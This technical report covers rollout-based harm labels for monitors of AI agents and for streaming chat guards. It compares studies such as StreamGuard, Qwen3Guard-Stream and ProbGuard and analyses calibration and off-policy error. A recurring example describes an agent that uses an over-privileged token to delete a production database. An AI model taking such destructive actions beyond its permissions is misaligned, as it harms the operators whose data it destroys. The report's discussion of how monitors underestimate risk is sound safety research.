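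*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion users running agents at once, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures. By the rule of three, ruling out a risk that small at a single prefix would take three billion rollouts without harm.

Pooling extends the range only for harms that have occurred often enough in the data for a model to learn their causes. If a catastrophic harm has never occurred in any rollout, a low score is no reason to skip a permission check. We can establish without any rollouts that an access token that can't delete production volumes would have saved the database, whatever the agent decided at step 3.

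## How the labels depend on the model that continues the run

If the rollout policy differs from the target policy, the target's risk from the same prefix can be many times higher or lower than the label, and running more rollouts doesn't correct this error.

Suppose ten steps remain after a prefix, and a model has a fixed chance $p$ of taking a destructive action at each of them. The harm probability is then $1-(1-p)^{10}$.

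| Rollout model | $p$ per step | $h$, 10 steps left | Harmful rollouts expected of 16 | $h$, 100 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Typical | 2% | 0.18 | 2.9 | 0.87 |
| Reckless | 10% | 0.65 | 10.4 | 1.00 |

Each value of $h$ is correct for the model whose rollouts produced it, but a harm model trained on the cautious model's rollouts would understate the reckless model's risk by a factor of 65. Multiplying its estimates by a constant wouldn't fix this, because the ratio between two models' risks can change with the number of steps left. The typical model is 18 times as risky as the cautious one with ten steps left, but only nine times as risky with 100 left.

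Switching models can also change which prefix is riskier. In the database run, a weak model might never find the token, so its plan to delete a volume would be fairly harmless. But the same model might confuse two similar volume names that a stronger model would tell apart.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a process reward model into two parts. With $\mu$ for the rollout policy and $\pi$ for the target policy, their equation applied to harm reads

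$$f(x) - h^{\pi}(x) = \left[f(x) - h^{\mu}(x)\right] + \left[h^{\mu}(x) - h^{\pi}(x)\right]$$

More data and better training shrink only the first bracket. To measure the second, the team trained a process reward model on mathematical problems with images and compared its predictions with the success rate of a weak 2-billion-parameter model over 16 continuations. The predictions were too high, especially on problems unlike the training data. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found the same overestimation for weaker models and largely removed it by recalibrating the predictions. Harm estimates can be too low or too high, since a stronger rollout model may be more careful than the target or better at finding tokens.

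Qiao and colleagues correct for the mismatch by training several reward models and giving more weight to those that predict less success. For harm, the method would instead give more weight to those that predict more harm. But reweighting can't raise the estimate above the highest prediction, so if every model was trained on cautious rollouts and predicts about 0.01, the estimate can't reach 0.65.

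### Temperature, refusals and repairs

The same model can give different labels at different sampling temperatures. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely actions. If each step is a choice between one safe and one destructive action, and the destructive one has a 2% chance at temperature 1, that chance falls to 0.04% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 7% at 1.5. Over ten steps, $h$ is 0.004 at temperature 0.5, 0.18 at 1 and 0.51 at 1.5. The effect will be less regular in real agents because they sample token by token. Rollouts should still use the deployed agent's temperature. At temperature zero, the $K$ rollouts differ only if the tools respond differently.

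A rollout model that refuses to continue a suspicious run produces a harmless rollout, and so does one that crashes on a malformed tool call. Both failures make a step look safer. In mathematics, a rollout model's failures instead make a step look worse than it is. *SCAN* tested four rollout models on 3,400 solutions with human step labels. When the rollouts placed the first error too early, it was mostly on questions that the model rarely solved.

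Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts from step 3 of the database run end in a refusal, and two of the other four destroy the database. The label is 0.125 (2/16), or 0.5 (2/4) if we exclude the refusals. For a target that never refuses, 0.5 is the better estimate, but it may still be too low, because the rollout model probably refuses most often when the run is likely to cause harm. The judge should therefore record refusals and crashes separately from completed harmless runs.

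A capable rollout model can also repair a mistake that the target would not. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared rollout labels with human step labels in mathematics. Hard labels from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.52, and those from a 32-billion-parameter model in the same series scored only 0.55. The paper's correction uses another model to find rollouts that explicitly revise the step being labeled, and counts them as failures even if they reach the right answer. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 0.69.

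On the database run, the same correction would count a rollout as harmful whenever the agent abandons the plan it made at step 3. The agent abandoned that plan in all three harmless rollouts, so the label would rise from 0.625 to 1. A label of 1 is a reasonable way to record that step 3 was a mistake, but it is a bad forecast for an agent that often catches such mistakes.

*SCAN* instead adjusts for the completer's ability by dividing a step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole question, and it caps the result at 1. For harm, we would divide the step's harm probability by $h(x_0)$. If $h(x_0)$ is 0.001, a step that raises the risk to 0.002 and one that raises it to 0.9 both get the maximum label. With 16 rollouts, the estimate of $h(x_0)$ would also usually be zero, leaving the ratio undefined.

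### Labels that go stale during training

Labels from the target policy can become wrong when training changes that policy. If training reduces the typical model's chance of a destructive action from 2% to 0.1% per step, the stored labels overstate its risk by a factor of 18. If training for task success makes the agent take more risks, the labels understate the risk, which is the more dangerous error.

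Ordinary reward models have a milder version of this problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses how a language model in training drifts away from the answers its reward model learned from. If the reward model can't fit human preferences exactly, the best fit to the old answers is generally not the best fit to the new ones, even with unlimited data from the old model. The problem is milder because the correct reward for a given answer stays fixed in that analysis, while the correct harm label for a given prefix changes with the model that continues the run.

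*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) recommends testing process reward models on runs from the current target policy and updating them continuously. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates its reward model on one part of the data at the start of each training round, then uses it to score the rest.

Updating a reward model can also make it less accurate. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that when a reward model was naively updated during the training of Llama3.2-1B, its accuracy soon fell to near chance, and the policy did worse than with a frozen reward model. Balancing the updates helped. In a separate test with Qwen3-0.6B, balancing raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.4 to 16.7.

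For a harm model, we can check for stale labels by running new rollouts from a sample of stored prefixes after each round of training. Large changes take relatively few rollouts to detect. With 1,600 rollouts, an average risk of 0.18 has a standard error of at most 0.01, so a drop to 0.01 would be obvious. Detecting a doubling from 0.001 to 0.002 at two standard errors takes about 12,000 rollouts from each version of the agent.

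### Reweighting old rollouts

We could instead keep the old rollouts and weight each one by how much likelier the target policy was to produce it. Let $a_i$ be step $i$ and $c_i$ everything the agent has seen before it. The weight of a rollout that continues from step $t$ to step $T$ is

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{i=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid c_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid c_i)}$$

and the label becomes the average of $w(\tau)J(\tau)$. The tools' responses cancel out because both policies act in the same environment. The new label is unbiased as long as the rollout policy has some chance of producing every harmful continuation that the target might produce. A model that always refuses doesn't satisfy this, and no weighting can recover harms that it never causes.

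In the ten-step example, converting the typical model's rollouts into labels for the cautious model works well. If runs stop at the first destructive action, harmful rollouts get weights between 0.05 and 0.06, and the average label falls from 0.18 to the correct 0.01. Converting the cautious model's rollouts into labels for the reckless model works much less well, because each harmful rollout gets a weight between 39 and 100. With 16 rollouts, the label is zero 85% of the time and otherwise at least 2.4, which is impossible for a probability. Individual labels are therefore useless, even though they average to the correct 0.65 over many repetitions.

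The weights become unstable over long runs even when the two models are equally cautious, because the models word their reasoning and tool calls differently. Let $1+c$ be the average squared likelihood ratio for one token. If the ratios are independent, the average squared weight over $n$ tokens is $(1+c)^n$, and $K$ reweighted rollouts give roughly as much information as $K/(1+c)^n$ rollouts from the target. With $c = 0.01$ and ten steps of 200 tokens each, $(1+c)^n$ is over 400 million.

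*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a lower bound on the variance that grows exponentially with the number of steps $H$, under some additional assumptions. Two common refinements don't remove the problem. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which would keep a harm label between 0 and 1. But *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that this method can need on the order of $2^H$ runs to reduce its error by a constant. Per-decision weighting multiplies each reward by only the ratios up to that point. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) shows that this doesn't always reduce the variance. It makes no difference for a harm judge that gives one verdict at the end of a run, since all the ratios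 apply to that verdict.

Reweighting is still useful for slightly stale labels. If a small training update gives $c = 0.0001$, the divisor for the same 2,000 tokens is only 1.22. Reweighting requires the probability of every token, including hidden reasoning tokens, under both versions of the model.

### Which agent's risk to measure

A monitor for one agent needs to predict that agent's current risk, so that a prediction of 0.2 means harm in a fifth of the agent's runs. For other purposes, a different rollout policy can make sense.

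A competent recovering agent would check which volume it was about to delete. It would avoid data loss when continuing from any prefix in the database table up to step 5, so the label would stay near zero until the deletion. An operator can use such labels to see whether there is still time to hand the run to someone more careful, but would get no warning from them at step 3.

Even step 1 gets a high label under the worst plausible continuation, because the project files contain a token with rights over the whole account. This is a good reason to remove the token, but we can learn little from the label about the agent's choices.

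*Rewarding Progress* (2024) found a similar limit in mathematics, using a separate "prover" policy to score the steps of the model being trained. Step rewards from very capable or very poor provers improved the model no more than rewards for final answers did. A prover helps only if its scores distinguish between the model's actions, and an agent that always recovers or always causes harm would give every action the same score.

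To measure the worst plausible continuation, one has to change the continuations themselves, for instance by using several models of varying recklessness, and take the highest label. The set of models must be limited to plausible ones, because for almost any prefix there is some conceivable policy that will cause harm. Taking the worst of $K$ ordinary rollouts only reproduces the "at least one" rule, whose labels depend on $K$. Another standard measure, conditional value at risk, averages the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. If the judge only answers yes or no, this average equals $h/\alpha$, capped at 1, and so adds no information to $h$. It becomes informative if the judge grades how bad the damage is.

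The current agent's risk seems the best default label for training a harm model, because one can check the predictions against what the agent does. The worst-case label is more useful for deciding what permissions to grant, particularly when an action can't be undone.

### Safety critics in robotics

Researchers in robotics faced the same choice when they trained safety critics, models that predict the chance that a robot's behaviour will end in a failure such as a fall. A safety critic doesn't need $K$ continuations from every state. It learns from single transitions using the recursion

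$$Q(s,a) = C(s) + \left(1-C(s)\right)\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $C(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The value is the chance of failure if $\gamma = 1$. With a smaller $\gamma$, distant failures count for less. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a certain failure ten steps away gets a value of only 0.6.

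Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a critic for a policy that the critic itself restricts. The robot may not take actions whose predicted failure probability is above a threshold. Data from earlier, riskier policies would make the critic too pessimistic, because even a cautious action looks dangerous if a random policy acts next. To avoid this, they trained the critic on a separate store of recent runs. They did not deliberately correct for underestimated risk, and their safety guarantee assumes an exact critic. But during pre-training they collected data on actions just below the threshold, where the critic most needed to be accurate. In simulation, a four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as without the critic.

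In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) used two policies, one for the task and another that takes over when a critic predicts too much risk. The critic evaluates the two policies in combination. To avoid underestimating risk, they trained it beforehand on recorded failures, then updated it as the robot learned. In a task where a robot had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours, leaving out the initial training hurt performance badly, and much more than leaving out the later updates. So a somewhat outdated critic can still be useful if it was trained on enough failures. A recovery policy that planned with a learned model of the environment also did much better on the block tasks than one without such a model, perhaps because the planning compensated for errors in the critic.

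Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a critic to evaluate the current policy and deliberately overestimate its risk in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*. An extra term in the loss raises the predicted failure probability for actions the policy would take and lowers it for actions already in the data, so untested actions are rated as riskier. They also limited how much the policy could change in one update, so that the critic's estimates would not become outdated too quickly. The method reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Failures still occurred when the permitted failure probability was set to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

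The first two critics raise the question of whether an agent's monitor should be on during the rollouts. If the monitor will block dangerous actions in deployment, rollouts without it overstate the deployed system's risk. But if the monitor is on and reliably blocks the deletion at step 6 of the database run, step 3 gets a label near zero. A harm model trained on such labels stops giving early warning, because its low estimates depend on the monitor blocking the final action. It seems better to train the harm model on rollouts without the monitor and measure the protected system's risk separately.

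Making harm labels more pessimistic may prevent some underestimates, but a prediction of 0.2 then no longer means that harm follows in a fifth of runs.

### Rollouts compared with judges and people

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compared step labels from rollouts with labels from a 72-billion-parameter judge model and from an existing dataset of human labels. The rollouts and the judge labelled the same 860,000 solutions. The team tested the models trained on each set of labels on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution, and on choosing the best of eight answers.

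| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels were the worst for finding errors, even though the human-labeled dataset was less than a third of the size. They were weak mainly on difficult problems. They gave the highest F1, 74.0, on GSM8K's grade-school questions, but only 19.8 on Omni-MATH's competition problems, where human labels gave 44.3. The paper attributes this weakness to the method depending heavily on the model that continues the run.

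The order reversed when the models chose among finished answers. The differences were small, and majority voting did better than all three, at 66.2%. Still, one would expect this reversal if rollouts predict outcomes better than they identify mistakes.

The paper's remedy was to keep only solutions where the rollouts and the judge gave the same location for the first error. This left about 40% of the data, and the model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

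Harm labels also depend on the completer, and a judge or a person is again a better source than rollouts for deciding whether a step is itself a violation. The table's ranking doesn't apply to forecasting, where rollouts from the target agent measure the right quantity directly. Each rollout score already includes everything that may happen later, so multiplying the scores of successive steps counts the same future several times. In the paper, the last step's score worked better than the product or the minimum for these labels. A harm monitor should likewise use the latest prediction as the current risk of the run.

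Filtering by agreement between the judge and the rollouts would be harmful here. A judge would probably pass step 3 of the database run because it is a read-only call, but its harm probability estimated from rollouts is 0.625. The filter would discard this example, although early warnings like this are the main reason to run rollouts. Sending such disagreements to a person would be better.

A second cleaning method, from *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, has a similar flaw. It replaces a label with the trained model's own prediction whenever the two differ by more than a set amount. In a dataset with one rollout per prefix and an average risk of 0.001, a model that has so far learned only the average would predict 0.001 for every prefix. That is far from every harmful label (1) and close to every harmless one (0), so the method would replace all the harmful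 labels with 0.001.

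## Experiments on partly written answers

The closest direct tests of rollout labels for harm come from chat answers. A chat service usually displays an answer while the model is still writing it, so a guard model (a model that classifies text or actions as safe or unsafe) has to judge the answer from the part written so far. The prefix is the user's prompt plus that part of the answer, and each step adds one token (a word or word fragment). Three systems, Qwen3Guard-Stream, StreamGuard and ProbGuard, label such prefixes by sampling continuations.

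*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out two extra ways a guard can fail when it reads an answer while it is still being written. It may stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or stop a harmful one after the user has already read the harmful part. To avoid stopping harmless answers, the guard needs to know how answers with the same beginning usually continue, which is what rollouts measure.

### Labels copied from the finished answer

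The simplest way to label partial answers without rollouts is to judge each finished answer once and copy the verdict to all its prefixes. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, who introduced StreamGuard in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), say that Anthropic's jailbreak filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) learn from labels of this kind. They object that copying marks a neutral opening such as "The" as unsafe whenever the answer later turns harmful.

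If the target policy wrote an answer, copying the verdict on the full answer to each of its prefixes gives unbiased estimates of their harm probabilities. The rest of the answer is one random draw from the policy's possible continuations of each prefix, so the copied verdict is a rollout label with $K = 1$. A single label can be far from the true probability, but a model trained on many of them learns to predict it. For example, if 30% of the answers that begin with "The" after a certain prompt end up harmful, the model learns to predict 0.3 at that point.

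Copied labels have two weaknesses. First, all the prefixes of an answer share one verdict, so an answer of 300 tokens supplies 300 labels but only one independent observation, which a flexible model may memorise. Second, the labels depend on where the answers came from. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, note that safety-trained models rarely write unsafe answers, so they used base models, which lack that training, to produce some. Copied labels in such a dataset estimate how often an opening leads to harm in the dataset, which can differ from the rate in deployment that rollouts from the target policy estimate.

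None of the three rollout studies trained a model on copied labels from the same answers, so it's unclear how much the extra rollouts help. This matters for agents because copied labels require no runs beyond those the agent has already completed.

Copied labels can produce a useful guard. *Constitutional Classifiers* tested its system on 10,000 answers obtained through jailbreaks, and the system blocked 96.7% of them. The paper then cut the answers off at the token where the output classifier had flagged them, to check whether harmful information had already got through. The system had failed to stop the text early enough in 1.17% of the attempts.

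Two later guards keep the answer-level label but change the loss. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The loss does not penalise the probe for rating a harmless opening as harmless, even if the answer later turns harmful, but it heavily penalises any confident alarm during a harmless answer. This suits a filter that blocks everything after one alarm, but it means the probe's score is not a forecast, since a prefix with $h = 0.9$ can get a low score without penalty.

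*Kelp* (2025) warns against training only on an answer's last token, because the guard then learns to flag harm late and its scores on earlier tokens are unconstrained. *Kelp*'s own loss assumes that an answer goes from benign to harmful once and never back. That is reasonable once the user has seen harmful text. Before then, $h$ can fall as well as rise. In the database run, for example, it falls if the agent asks for permission.

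### Qwen3Guard-Stream: finding where harm begins

Zhao and colleagues used rollouts to locate the token at which an answer becomes harmful. They started from answers already labeled "unsafe" or "controversial" and processed each one as follows.

1. Take the prefix that ends at each token of the answer.
2. Let several different language models continue it, and have the full-answer version of Qwen3Guard judge every completed answer.
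3. Flag the token if at least 85% of the completed answers are unsafe or controversial.
4. Show each flagged prefix to a second judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, with instructions to assess only the text so far and not to predict what follows.
5. Find the first token that both checks call unsafe. Give it and every later token the answer's original label, and treat all earlier tokens as safe.

The method adapts the agreement filter from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. Zhao and colleagues added the second judge because rollouts can overestimate the risk of a harmless token. They say this happens because language models may produce harmful continuations whatever the token is. After a bad enough prompt, for example, even "Sure" may lead to harm nine times out of ten.

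The 0.9 would then be correct as a forecast, and too high only as an estimate of whether the text already violates the policy. The second judge checks for such a violation, so the final label marks harm that has already happened, and the forecast is used only as a filter.

The threshold has much the same effect. In the database run, the labels after steps 3, 4 and 5 are 0.625, 0.75 and 0.75, all below 85%, so the rule would select step 6, the deletion itself, even without a second judge.

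Sampling noise also means that rollouts alone will tend to place the boundary too early, because the rule looks for the first token that passes the threshold. If $K = 16$, a token needs 14 harmful rollouts to pass. A prefix with $h = 0.7$ passes by luck about 10% of the time, so in a stretch of ten such prefixes, each with fresh rollouts, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. The second judge can catch some of these mistakes.

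The report gives little evidence that the labels are accurate. In pilot experiments, the 85% threshold gave "strong alignment with human safety annotations", but the report gives no figure for that agreement. It also doesn't test the effect of removing or changing individual token-labelling steps, so we can't tell what the rollouts contributed beyond the second judge.

To compare the trained guard with human judgment, the team had annotators mark the first unsafe sentence in each answer. They marked sentences rather than tokens because people agree poorly about single tokens. The team discarded answers on which the annotators disagreed. On the remaining 813 answers, the guard's first alarm fell inside the marked sentence almost 86% of the time. On 569 examples that also included the model's reasoning, the guard detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

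Kavumba and colleagues, who used the same 813 answers, report that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of them. A rule that always flagged the first sentence would therefore have beaten the 86%, though it would be useless in practice. The comparison shows that this test contains few answers that begin harmlessly and turn harmful later, which are the cases where forecasting should help most.

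*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) replaces the harmful share with labels from a model, Kimi-K2.6, which marks the text up to the end of each sentence as safe or unsafe. The developers also have a model write safe continuations of safe openings, so that the guard learns not to react to openings that can also precede harmful text. The guard learns from these examples that a harmless ending is possible, but not how likely it is.

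### StreamGuard: predicting the harmful share

StreamGuard is much closer to the method in this report. Kavumba and colleagues train it to predict the expected harmfulness of a partial answer's continuations, with no threshold and no check on whether the text is already unsafe. Their example is an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A guard trained to find the point where text becomes unsafe may still classify this as safe, whereas StreamGuard should give it a high score if the likely continuations are harmful.

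In the notation used here, the target is

$$h^{q}(x_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q(\cdot \mid x_t)}\left[J(\tau)\right], \qquad q = \sum_{j} \alpha_j \pi_j$$

where $J$ may return any score from 0 to 1 and the rollout policy $q$ is a mixture of several models $\pi_j$ with weights $\alpha_j$. The team sampled four continuations each from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 72B, at temperature 0.7. The 8-billion-parameter full-answer version of Qwen3Guard scored all 16, and their average became the soft label. For the last token of an answer, the team used the dataset's own label. They sampled rollouts only for unsafe prompts, on the grounds that the unsafe answers in their datasets all came from such prompts.

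With equal weights, the label estimates the average of the four models' harm probabilities. If the Llama models cause harm in 60% of continuations and the Qwen models in 10%, the label is about 0.35, which is wrong for every one of the four models. This average may be useful for a guard that has to protect many different chat models, but it would not suit a monitor for one particular agent.

The comparison with Qwen3Guard-Stream uses the same 813 unsafe answers. An alarm needs two consecutive tokens above the threshold, and it counts as on time if it comes before the end of the marked sentence. The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard missed 4.9% of the answers (about 40), while the strict version of Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size, which treats controversial text as unsafe, missed 7.9% (about 64). StreamGuard was on time for 92.6% of the answers, compared with 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

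Every answer in the set is unsafe and any early alarm counts as on time, so a guard that always raised the alarm would get a perfect score. XSTest-Response provides a check against this, with harmless answers that resemble harmful ones. The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of these and its rival 4.6%, so its extra detections didn't come from indiscriminate alarms. The result is less clear in the middle size class, where StreamGuard missed fewer harmful answers (4.8% against 6.3%) but flagged more harmless ones (6.0% against 4.9%).

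StreamGuard's average F1 score on six general benchmarks for harmful answers was 81.9, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The full-answer Qwen3Guard that had judged the rollouts scored 83.6. StreamGuard therefore recovered about half of the F1 points that Qwen3Guard loses on partial text.

The labels may not explain all of this difference, because the two guards also start from different language models (Llama 3 and Qwen3) and learn from different data. StreamGuard's training data include the training splits of some of the benchmark datasets. A cleaner test would be to train one model twice on the same answers, once with boundary labels and once with rollout shares.

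Rollout labels also proved easy to reuse with other models because each label belongs to a piece of text. A boundary label refers to a token number, which changes when another model divides the text into different tokens. Kavumba and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on labels built for Llama 3. It missed 3.5% of the unsafe answers, compared with 5.5% for the Llama model of the same size. A 0.3-billion-parameter Gemma model missed 4.8%, but it flagged 11.6% of the harmless answers in XSTest-Response.

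StreamGuard needs rollouts only for training. In use, its largest version takes 9.5 milliseconds per decision, slightly less than the 9.8 milliseconds Llama 3 8B takes to generate a token.

### How StreamGuard's labels affect its behaviour

Kavumba and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter guard using different rollout models and different ways of combining the 16 scores. In the table, "false alarms" means the share of harmless XSTest-Response answers that the guard flagged.

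| Label | F1, six benchmarks | On time | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, four models | 81.9 | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Beta mean | 81.4 | 90.3% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Median | 81.2 | 90.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Maximum | 79.0 | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Minimum | 80.9 | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Mean, Llama 3 8B only | 80.9 | 93.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Mean, Qwen2.5 7B only | 80.4 | 85.9% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
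| Mean, two models, 32 rollouts | 81.1 | 90.3% | 6.5% | 4.3% |

If the judge's scores are mostly close to 0 or 1, taking the maximum is effectively the "at least one" rule. It produced the most sensitive guard and the most false alarms, and F1 on the WildGuardTest benchmark fell from 77.8 to 71.2. The rollouts came only from unsafe prompts, where harmful continuations are common, so the results would probably be worse for rare harms.

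The minimum instead requires all 16 continuations to be harmful. This strict rule worked best for finding errors in mathematics, but for harm it gave the worst results on timing. The guard flagged 9.0% of the answers late and missed another 8.6%.

The median is close to a hard label with a threshold of one half, so comparing it with the mean gives some evidence on whether soft or hard labels work better for harm. The mean did slightly better on all four measures. Its miss rate was 1.4 points lower than the median's, which varied by 0.9 points between training runs. The "Beta mean" is presumably a Bayesian average that pulls extreme labels towards the middle. It lowered false alarms slightly but missed more harmful answers.

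The choice of rollout model mattered more than any of this except the minimum and maximum. The guard was on time for 93.8% of the answers with continuations from Llama 3 8B alone, and for 85.9% with Qwen2.5 7B alone. This gap of 7.9 points is nearly three times StreamGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream. Late alarms rose from 1.6% to 6.3% of answers, perhaps because Qwen more often refuses or changes course after a bad opening, which would give early prefixes lower labels. Kavumba and colleagues warn that rollout models with "excessive refusal behavior" lower the estimated risk, but they don't report how often each model refused.

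Each guard may be predicting correctly for the model whose rollouts it was trained on. The benchmark can't show whether this is so, because it uses fixed answers and doesn't measure how often a given model would have continued them harmfully. It gives higher scores to earlier alarms, so it favours the guard trained on rollouts from the more harmful model.

The two-model mixture with 32 rollouts did slightly worse than four models with 16. This suggests that a variety of models helps more than a larger $K$, but the comparison changes both at once. No experiment on StreamGuard varies only the number of rollouts.

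Finally, the team varied how many prefixes they labelled. In the densest of eight additional schedules, they labelled each of the first 64 tokens and then every fourth one. In the sparsest, they labelled the first token and then every eighth. Across all eight, F1 stayed between 81.1 and 82.0, the on-time rate between 92.4% and 93.5%, and the false-alarm rate between 4.1% and 5.7%. The sparsest schedule did about as well as the main one.

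For an answer of 512 tokens, labelling every token takes 8,192 rollouts, while the sparsest schedule takes about 1,000. The sparser schedule loses little information because one more token seldom changes an answer's likely outcome. Agent steps are much larger than tokens, and step 3 of the database run alone raises $h$ by 0.5, so labelling only one step in eight would lose more.

### ProbGuard: calibration after a few tokens

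*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a score of 0.3 means that 30% of continuations are harmful, which the StreamGuard experiments did not check. Each of three chat models (Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B) began an answer and then continued it 16 times at temperature 1, for up to 512 tokens. Because the monitored model produced its own continuations, the labels describe the target policy. Training used 3,000 harmful prompts and prefixes of 5 to 15 tokens.

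At each position, the guard receives a weighted average of the 50 most likely tokens, not just the token that the model chose. This input can show, for example, that the model nearly refused.

The main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and label:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i) - \hat{h}(x_i)\right)^2$$

A perfect Brier score is zero. A second measure, expected calibration error, sorts the predictions into ten bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the mean label in each. After ten tokens of Qwen3-8B's answers to prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, ProbGuard had a Brier score of 0.014 and a calibration error of 0.025. The best of the 13 other methods, Qwen3Guard-Stream, had 0.115 and 0.098. ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of model and dataset, ranging from 0.004 to 0.069.

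The comparison is unfair to most of the other methods, which were built to recognise harmful text, not to forecast it. Qwen3Guard-Stream, for example, is meant to give ten harmless words a low score even if they usually lead to something harmful, but this comparison counts that low score as an error.

A version of ProbGuard that reads only the chosen tokens was trained on the same rollout labels. Its Brier score on the same test was 0.016, almost as good as the full version's, and its calibration error was lower, at 0.018. The full version's unusual input therefore adds little for Qwen3-8B, although it helps more for Llama3-8B. Most of the improvement over the older guards seems to come from training on the rollout labels.

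Huang and colleagues also used ProbGuard to stop jailbreaks after the first ten tokens. Across six attacks on Qwen3-8B, the average success rate fell from 54% to 0.8% on one set of 100 prompts and from 38% to 0.7% on another. Every prompt was harmful, so the test doesn't measure how many harmless answers the same threshold would block.

### How accurate are 16 rollouts?

To choose $K$, Huang and colleagues labelled the same prefixes with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 rollouts and treated the 128-rollout label as the truth. The reported error falls to 0.0254 at $K = 64$ and is zero by definition at 128.

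These figures look as if the smaller samples were subsets of the 128. If they were, a label from $K$ rollouts shares $K$ of its outcomes with the reference, and the typical difference between the two is

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{K} - \frac{1}{128}}$$

where $s^2$ is the average of $h(1-h)$ over the prefixes. Solving for $s$ gives 0.296, 0.304, 0.300 and 0.287 for the four smaller values of $K$, which is nearly constant. If the samples had been independent of the reference, the minus sign would be a plus, and the four values would fall from 0.28 to 0.17. So the subset explanation fits well, though the paper doesn't state how the team drew the samples.

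The error against the true harm probability is then $s/\sqrt{K}$, with $s$ about 0.297:

| $K$ | Reported error | Estimated true error | Labels on the other side of the threshold from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.101 | 0.105 | 5.6% |
| 16 | 0.071 | 0.074 | 3.6% |
| 32 | 0.046 | 0.053 | 2.8% |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.8% |
| 128 | 0 | 0.026 | 0 |

The reported figures are nearly right for 8 and 16 rollouts. At 64, the table understates the error by about a third because half of the reference consists of the same outcomes. Even 128 rollouts don't quite come within 0.025 of the truth, so it would be too optimistic to read the table as showing that 64 do.

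The team's choice of 16 is still sensible for these prefixes. But the table measures the error of single labels, not of a model trained on them. Pooling may make a smaller $K$ with more prompts just as good, but nobody in these three studies tested this by training guards at several values of $K$ on a fixed budget.

We can use the same $s$ to separate label noise from the guard's error. With 16 rollouts, label noise contributes about $0.297^2/16 = 0.0055$ to the Brier score. Subtracting this from ProbGuard's 0.0141 on the same model and dataset leaves 0.0086, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.09 in the predicted probability. The guard is therefore accurate enough to distinguish a 10% risk from a 60% risk, but we can't conclude that it could distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

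### The judge behind the calibration scores

Huang and colleagues trained their own judge, CalibEval, to mark the rollouts. On 1,000 PKU-SafeRLHF answers, its verdicts matched the dataset's labels 94.3% of the time. It caught 94.4% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless ones. GPT-5 caught 99.6% but flagged 41.4% of the harmless answers, and Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had similar results. These three strong models all differ from the labels in the same direction, probably in part because they apply a different definition of harm from the dataset's. A judge trained for the task has the advantage of having learned which definition to apply.

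With CalibEval's error rates, a prefix that never leads to harm gets an average label of 0.058, and one that always does gets 0.944. This shift is tolerable for the prefixes in this study, but for an agent step with $h = 0.001$ it would be about 58 times the real risk.

The calibration test can't detect this problem, because the test labels come from the same procedure as the training labels. A guard that predicts 0.058 for a completely safe prefix looks perfectly calibrated. To check its probabilities, someone would have to sample new continuations from the deployed model, including continuations of prefixes the guard classifies as safe, and have people judge them.

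### From harmful prompts to ordinary use

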